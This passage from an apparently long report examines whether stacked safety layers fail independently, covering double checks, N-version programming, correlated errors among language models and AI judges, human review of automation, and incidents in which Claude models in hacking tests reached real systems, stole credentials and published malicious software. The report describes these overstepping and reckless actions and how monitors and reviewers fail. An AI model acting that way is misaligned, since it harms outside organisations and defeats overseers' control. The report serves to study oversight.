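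The average combines sharply different results for more and less experienced nurses. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also compared how the same nurses performed alone and as the first checker in a pair, which is a very direct measure of relaxation. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers.

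Results from real wards are less encouraging than the trial's. *Evaluating independent double checks* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) examined a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for most high-risk drugs. Errors and harm to patients did not change. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the data covered 37,968 doses over 40 months, and a double check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a single check.

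Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues from such results that hospitals should stop making double checks compulsory. Her strongest evidence is that only 1% of the required checks her team watched at a children's hospital were truly independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went, so the second nurse could easily repeat the first one's mistake. This is a good reason to doubt double-checking as hospitals practise it, but not good evidence that nurses relax, because a nurse whose colleague has just read out the wrong dose may be trying as hard as ever. The article also understates the benefit of working in pairs, since the pairs in her own trial caught more errors overall.

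The second person's task may matter more than their presence. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation in which second nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Added checks have also helped in practice. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomized trial in which emergency doctors who regularly went over cases with one another had fewer adverse events, mainly because there were fewer near misses.

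### Do drivers offset their seat belts?

The best-known claim that safety measures make people less careful is about cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety equipment the US government had required since the 1960s had not reduced road deaths. He concluded that better-protected drivers took more risks, so additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. Economists call this risk compensation, which is close to what Sagan means by overcompensation.

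Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules by projecting earlier trends forward, so his conclusion depends on the accuracy of that projection. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav could make a better comparison because US states passed seat belt laws at different times. In a 2003 paper, they found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people more.

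The later result is more convincing for seat belts, but Peltzman's mechanism still deserves attention because the added risk can fall on people outside the car. If a belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, drivers would need to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so even a slight increase in careless driving leaves them worse off.

### How much relaxation would cancel the benefit?

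An added layer raises the risk only if p′q′ exceeds p, as in the inequality at the start of this report. Three of the experiments give enough figures to check this. In them, p is the miss rate of a person working alone, p′ is the miss rate of one member of a pair, and q′ is the share of those misses that the partner also misses.

| | Alone (p) | In a pair (p′) | Partner also misses (q′) | Pair together (p′q′) |
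|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operators, Cymek and colleagues | 22% | 41% | 32% | 13% |
| Image inspectors without shared marks, Cymek | 60% | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Less experienced nurses, Westbrook and colleagues | 27% | about 42% | about 79% | 33% |

For the plant operators, a "miss" is a decision that nobody fully checked, since the automation in that experiment never failed. Each operator's miss rate almost doubled in a pair, but pairs still missed less than single operators because the partner caught two thirds of those misses. The less experienced nurses' individual miss rate rose by a smaller factor, about one and a half, yet their pairs did slightly worse than single nurses. The second check caught only about a fifth of what the first had missed, and it needed to catch more than a third for pairs to do better. This is the only one of the three cases in which the inequality seems to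 hold, and the difference could be due to chance.

Another of Skitka's experiments allows a similar calculation when the added layer is a machine. An automated aid was silent or wrong on 12 of 100 events, and students who had it handled about 6 of those 12 correctly, compared with about 12 for students without it. Students with the aid did better on the other 88 events and finished with 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7. At those rates, the aid would have stopped raising the total if it had been silent or wrong on about 20 events in 100. That figure is rough because Skitka scored some of the 12 events more leniently than the rest.

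### Accidents that did not happen

Disaster inquiries are a poor guide to how often an added safety layer prevents an accident, because they happen only when the last layer fails. If a backstop stops 99 accidents out of 100, inquiries will cover only the one it missed.

This bias also affects the question of whether adding a safety layer makes people relax the others. After an accident, investigators look for signs that people had been relying on the last layer, and they usually find some. To know whether that reliance mattered, they would have to look for the same signs where nothing went wrong. For example, BP sent its cement testers home from Macondo without running the test, but investigators would also need to know how many other operators skipped it on wells that turned out to be sound.

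Some of the successes are on record. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had brought another kick under control at Macondo a month before the blowout. In the Det Norske Veritas study, the blind shear ram controlled only six wells out of 11, but if all 11 would otherwise have stayed out of control, it still prevented more than half of the blowouts. Having a ram would then make things worse only if trusting it led crews to lose control of their wells more than 2.2 times as often. The figure for smoke alarms is nearly the same. Taken at face value, the death rates in reported fires mean that homes with working alarms would need to have more than twice as many fires to lose the benefit.

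Ground-proximity warnings, which sound an alarm when a crew is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, are a more encouraging example. The United States required them on large airliners from the mid-1970s, and such crashes became much rarer. Controllers on the ground gained a similar low-altitude alarm at around the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the cockpit device. If pilots did grow less careful about terrain, the effect was too small to undo the improvement.

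The experiments leave out the kind of relaxation that mattered most in several of the disasters. They measure how closely people watch a screen or check a dose over an hour or two. At Boeing and at AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, designers relaxed by leaving protection out. A designer who removes a layer raises its miss rate to 1, far higher than a tired operator would. The system is then safer than before only if the new layer misses fewer cases than the old one did, and the Therac-25's software checks did not.

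## Do separate safety layers fail independently?

Separate safety layers usually do not fail independently, even when different people build them without any contact. Some cases are harder to catch than others, so a case that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next. The best evidence comes from software, where researchers have run many versions of a program on the same inputs and counted how often they fail together. Language models also share many errors, which limits how much one model can catch when it checks another. In most of these studies a second layer still helps, but much less than it would if the layers failed independently and their miss rates could be multiplied.

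### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The two units on Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same software. An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job, and the system runs them all on every input and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some supporters argued that voting would let each program be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was that hobbyists could supply the software by mail order.

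In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

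The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 126, calculated from the published test statistic. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

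Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible arrangements. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the teaching at one of them can't explain the faults.

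The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

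*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that groups of three programs that voted in the experiment were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable any particular system will be.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

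Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ be the share of them that would fail on a given input. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

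P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so programs from teams that never communicate will on average fail together more often than they would if the joint failure rate were just that product.

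Suppose that 200 of 1,000 inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 100 inputs, or 1 in 10. Both programs fail on 50 inputs, because the 100 inputs that the first program fails on are all hard and the second program fails on half of them. Multiplying the two failure rates would give only 10. In the earlier notation, the second program's average miss rate is 0.1, but its miss rate on the cases that reach it (q′) is 0.5.

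Designers who multiply the two programs' failure rates can underestimate joint failures by a larger factor when the programs are more reliable. If only 10 inputs in 1,000 are hard, and each program fails on 5 of them, multiplication predicts 0.025 joint failures per 1,000 inputs. The true figure is 2.5, a hundred times as many.

Adding versions of a program reduces failures more slowly than it would if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they chose the spread for illustration. They also showed that if more than half of all programmers would get an input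 wrong, each additional pair of programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same reasoning applies to hardware, with operating conditions as the varying factor. For example, the cold on the morning of Challenger's launch made both O-rings more likely to fail.

One way out is to make the layers differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that use different methods, A and B, and so find different inputs hard:

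P(both fail) = (average of θ for A × average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. In the example with 200 hard inputs, suppose each method has its own set of 200. The number of joint failures then depends on the overlap:

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Inputs on which both programs fail |
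|---|---|
| 200 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 40 | 10, the same as under independence |
| 0 | 0 |

Two layers can in theory fail together less often than independent layers would, but designers seldom know which inputs will be hard for a given method. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they warn that a method chosen for being different may also be worse. They conclude that engineers have to measure dependence instead of assuming independence.

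Engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and about 4.6 million to be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the highest levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently.

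### The same experiment with AI agents

AI coding agents can now write dozens of versions of a program at little cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

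The agents' programs did not fail independently either. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ratio of about ten, but it probably understates the problem, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and greatly increased the number of overlaps expected by chance. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

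Most of the faults were in two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, thin triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so they gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. It looks like an ordinary mistake in geometry, although Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. A few other failures did come from an ambiguity about how to measure angles.

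The acceptance tests were unlikely to expose such a fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when the researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, the one very bad program accounts for 218 of the 387, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

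This was one small task, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The results support voting as protection against an unusually bad program, but they don't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates.

### Do methods for making AI safe share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai, whose example of ten stacked techniques appeared at the start of this report, also asked to what extent real AI safety techniques share the same failure conditions. They judged from the research literature whether each of seven techniques could fail under each of seven conditions.

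The conditions are:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
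- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | What developers do | Conditions under which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Reward a model for answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Use another model's ratings, based on written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | 6 |
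| Debate | Have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Have people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger system on the results | 2 |

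The first three techniques are the easiest to add to the way companies already train models, but they also overlap the most. All five weaknesses of human feedback are also weaknesses of the other two. If a developer combines these three, the second and third layers give no protection in the conditions most likely to defeat the first. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

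Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. This follows from the arithmetic, provided the first technique is not too unreliable.

The table records the judgements of two authors, who call their analysis exploratory, and contains no measurements. Where two techniques share a weakness, both could fail under the same condition, but the table doesn't show how likely the condition is or how likely either technique is to fail. The first condition differs from the others because an expensive technique fails by not being used. The table also rates two of its best-scoring techniques more favourably than the text does. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and Scientist AI could fail if a system becomes capable enough to develop goals of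 its own or to cause catastrophic harm without them. The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety testing and outside regulation, which might fail in quite different ways.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

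Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As AI models improve, each may therefore become a better checker while its remaining errors become more like those of other models.

Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

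*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough. Surprising events also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, whatever their methods.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of models gains from its size. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

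Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This number can never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, no matter how many such models are added. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

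Human judges also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Comparing the panel's vote with its best member is a little unfair, since nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. A panel can still protect a user from picking a bad model, as it did with the coding agents.

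### When one model checks another

A developer who uses one model to check another relies on the checker being right when the first model is wrong. Kim and colleagues show that this can fail when the checker grades answers by comparing them with its own, because it accepts any wrong answer that it would have given itself. In their data, such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

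Many developers try to avoid this by taking the checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much that helps. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false statements, and they measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If each model accepts a share p of the false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

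P(both accept a false statement) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, ρ serves nearly the same purpose as the beta factor described earlier. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Those figures come from one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With another method, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

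The formula shows why accuracy often matters more than variety. If two models each accept 10% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false statement 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0%. A developer may therefore do better with an accurate checker from the same family than with a less accurate one from a different family. The study covers only the simple case in which both models judge fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues think that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

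They also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so the models' shared error rate is at least the rate at which both do this. The method misses errors that the models make consistently, such as accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller".

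*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model to software that one AI system writes and another checks. Separate companies can train their models on much the same public code, so using a different supplier for the checker does not guarantee independence. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the first model's mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes from other sources. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and a higher ratio would mean that the checker is more likely to miss the mistakes the developer most needs it to catch.

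A check that works on a different principle may add more protection than another AI model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges of agents' actions together missed far more than they would have if their failures were independent, whereas a fixed rule layer combined with one judge came close to the rate expected from independent failures. Ghanem likewise argues that fixed checks and mathematical proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. If the specification is wrong, a program can pass all these checks and still be dangerous.

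## Have human reviewers and test boundaries worked as backstops for AI?

Human reviewers and test boundaries have both failed as backstops for AI, although reviewers do well under some conditions. People tend to miss the rare errors of a system that is usually right, especially if they have other work to do. In 2018 a safety driver who was looking at her phone did not stop an Uber test car from killing a pedestrian. Test boundaries are meant to isolate a model from the real world while its developers find out what it can do. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests that it believed had no internet connection. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the earliest case.

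### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

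| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "other", and never predicts that she will enter the car's path |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
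| 1.2 | It recognizes an emergency and holds back from braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous positions. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers for that situation.

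Uber had designed the 1-second pause because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause applied when avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, and it gave the driver time to take over. The car did not alert her when the pause began. After the second was up, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

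The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, ran closed-course tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle that supported it. After the crash Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's braking on, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

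That left the driver as the backstop. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee rode along to record events. Uber removed that person after a tablet made recording easier, so the driver had to do both jobs. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

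The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver could therefore have worked as a backstop, but Uber had left little else in place if the driver failed. Uber's reliance on the driver is clearest in the pause before braking, which it designed partly to let the driver act first. Uber switched off Volvo's system for a technical reason, but it is unlikely to have done so without someone at the wheel.

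The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

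The law journal article asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez only needed to be watching the road, not to respond instantly, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe, and it was unreasonable to design the system as if none of them would ever look away.

### Why supervising automation is hard

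Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at watching for occasional signals. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by asking volunteers to look for occasional double jumps in the movement of a clock-like hand. They started to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant and they have other tasks to do. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Participants caught only 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same, but 82% when it alternated between more and less reliable. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the failures. Researchers call such lapses in monitoring "complacency", which is closely related to automation bias,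 the tendency to accept a system's advice without enough checking.

The NTSB concludes that a better system is more likely to make its operator complacent. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less ready when the machine fails.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can change files or send messages on their own, make supervision harder still. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons. Users have to work with the agent and supervise it at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also repeatedly asks for permission, which leads to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

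Rare errors make this worse. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every two working weeks, after some 999 harmless ones. Careful reading almost never finds a problem, so the user has more reason each day to skip it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts that experienced programmers take with coding agents. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but the programmers are then checking the agent's work against evidence the agent supplied. If the agent has misinterpreted the task, its plan and its tests may both contain the error.

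### How well people review AI

Several recent studies have measured how well people review AI systems' work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with chatbot advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so the result shows that this training did not enable them to catch all of the errors. It does not show that they would have done better with no advice, because the study compared bad advice only with good advice.

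Long use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the targeted type in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop.

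The best-known figure for AI agents comes from Anthropic, which reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This rate doesn't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully, because a careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Judging how well users worked as a backstop would require knowing how many of the harmful requests they refused.

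Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users apparently stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This may be a sensible response to too many approval requests, but it gives them much the same job as the safety driver in Tempe.

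Human review works better when reviewers focus their effort on the cases that need it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% less reading.

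The radiologists in MASAI had several advantages over someone supervising an agent. They were experts answering one narrow question about one image at a time, and they could take as long as they needed. However, the trial is limited evidence about backstops because it compared people using AI with people working without it, and did not measure how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

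### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organization using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

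Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for systems built into products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Unless lawmakers rejected that delay, Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not yet bind anyone.

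Article 14 is unusual among safety rules in mentioning automation bias, but it sets no minimum review time per decision, no limit on alerts and no number of errors a reviewer must catch. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar criticism of governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether they realistically can.

A company can require human review and still get very little of it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that this happens when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Their article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. Uber's self-driving test programme is a good example of nominal oversight, even though Vasquez, the safety driver, had the authority to take over at any moment. The company had a rule against using phones, a camera that could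 have caught violations and supervisors who could have watched the video, but she still took her eyes off the road.

Kroll and colleagues warn that many current approaches to AI safety leave operators and users to notice and control risk, which shifts responsibility away from the organizations that design the system. Vasquez was the only one prosecuted, which fits this description. A company may still benefit from having a reviewer who cannot realistically catch the errors, because the reviewer can be held responsible afterwards.

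The proposed remedies are mostly meant to save human attention for the decisions that need it. Kasneci and Kasneci would let agents take low-risk actions automatically, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and require independent verification for high-risk ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers before they tire, and regular practice to keep their skills up. These proposals are consistent with the older experiments, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The proposals would also slow agents down, and companies use agents largely for their speed.

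### When the test boundary was open

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a typical test, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters and monitoring it adds to released models, to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic was relying on the boundary around the test as the backstop when it left these other safety layers off.

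On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, which it grouped into three incidents, in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Claude did not have to break out, because the test machines were online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

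In the most serious incident, Claude obtained passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

The misunderstanding also weakened a second safety layer, the model's own restraint. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so when Claude came across real systems, it took them for part of the exercise. This was a common-cause failure, because the same wrong belief had left the boundary open and given Claude a reason to think the systems beyond it weren't real.

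The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected the same, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern hopeful but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

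The false instructions cannot fully explain the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its tests. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. By September, it had identified two recurring faults in the models themselves. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which Anthropic called recklessness.

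### How long the failures went unnoticed

The first three incidents dated back as far as April. Anthropic found them on 24 July, one day after it started looking. It acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a check of the network connections could have exposed the problem months earlier. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

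The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which are records of what the models did. In August, while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

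Claude searched 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct by Claude. Human reviewers could not practically have done this alone, because one person reading a transcript a minute would need more than 75 years of full-time work. But models from the same company share many of their errors, so finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found a different kind of incident.

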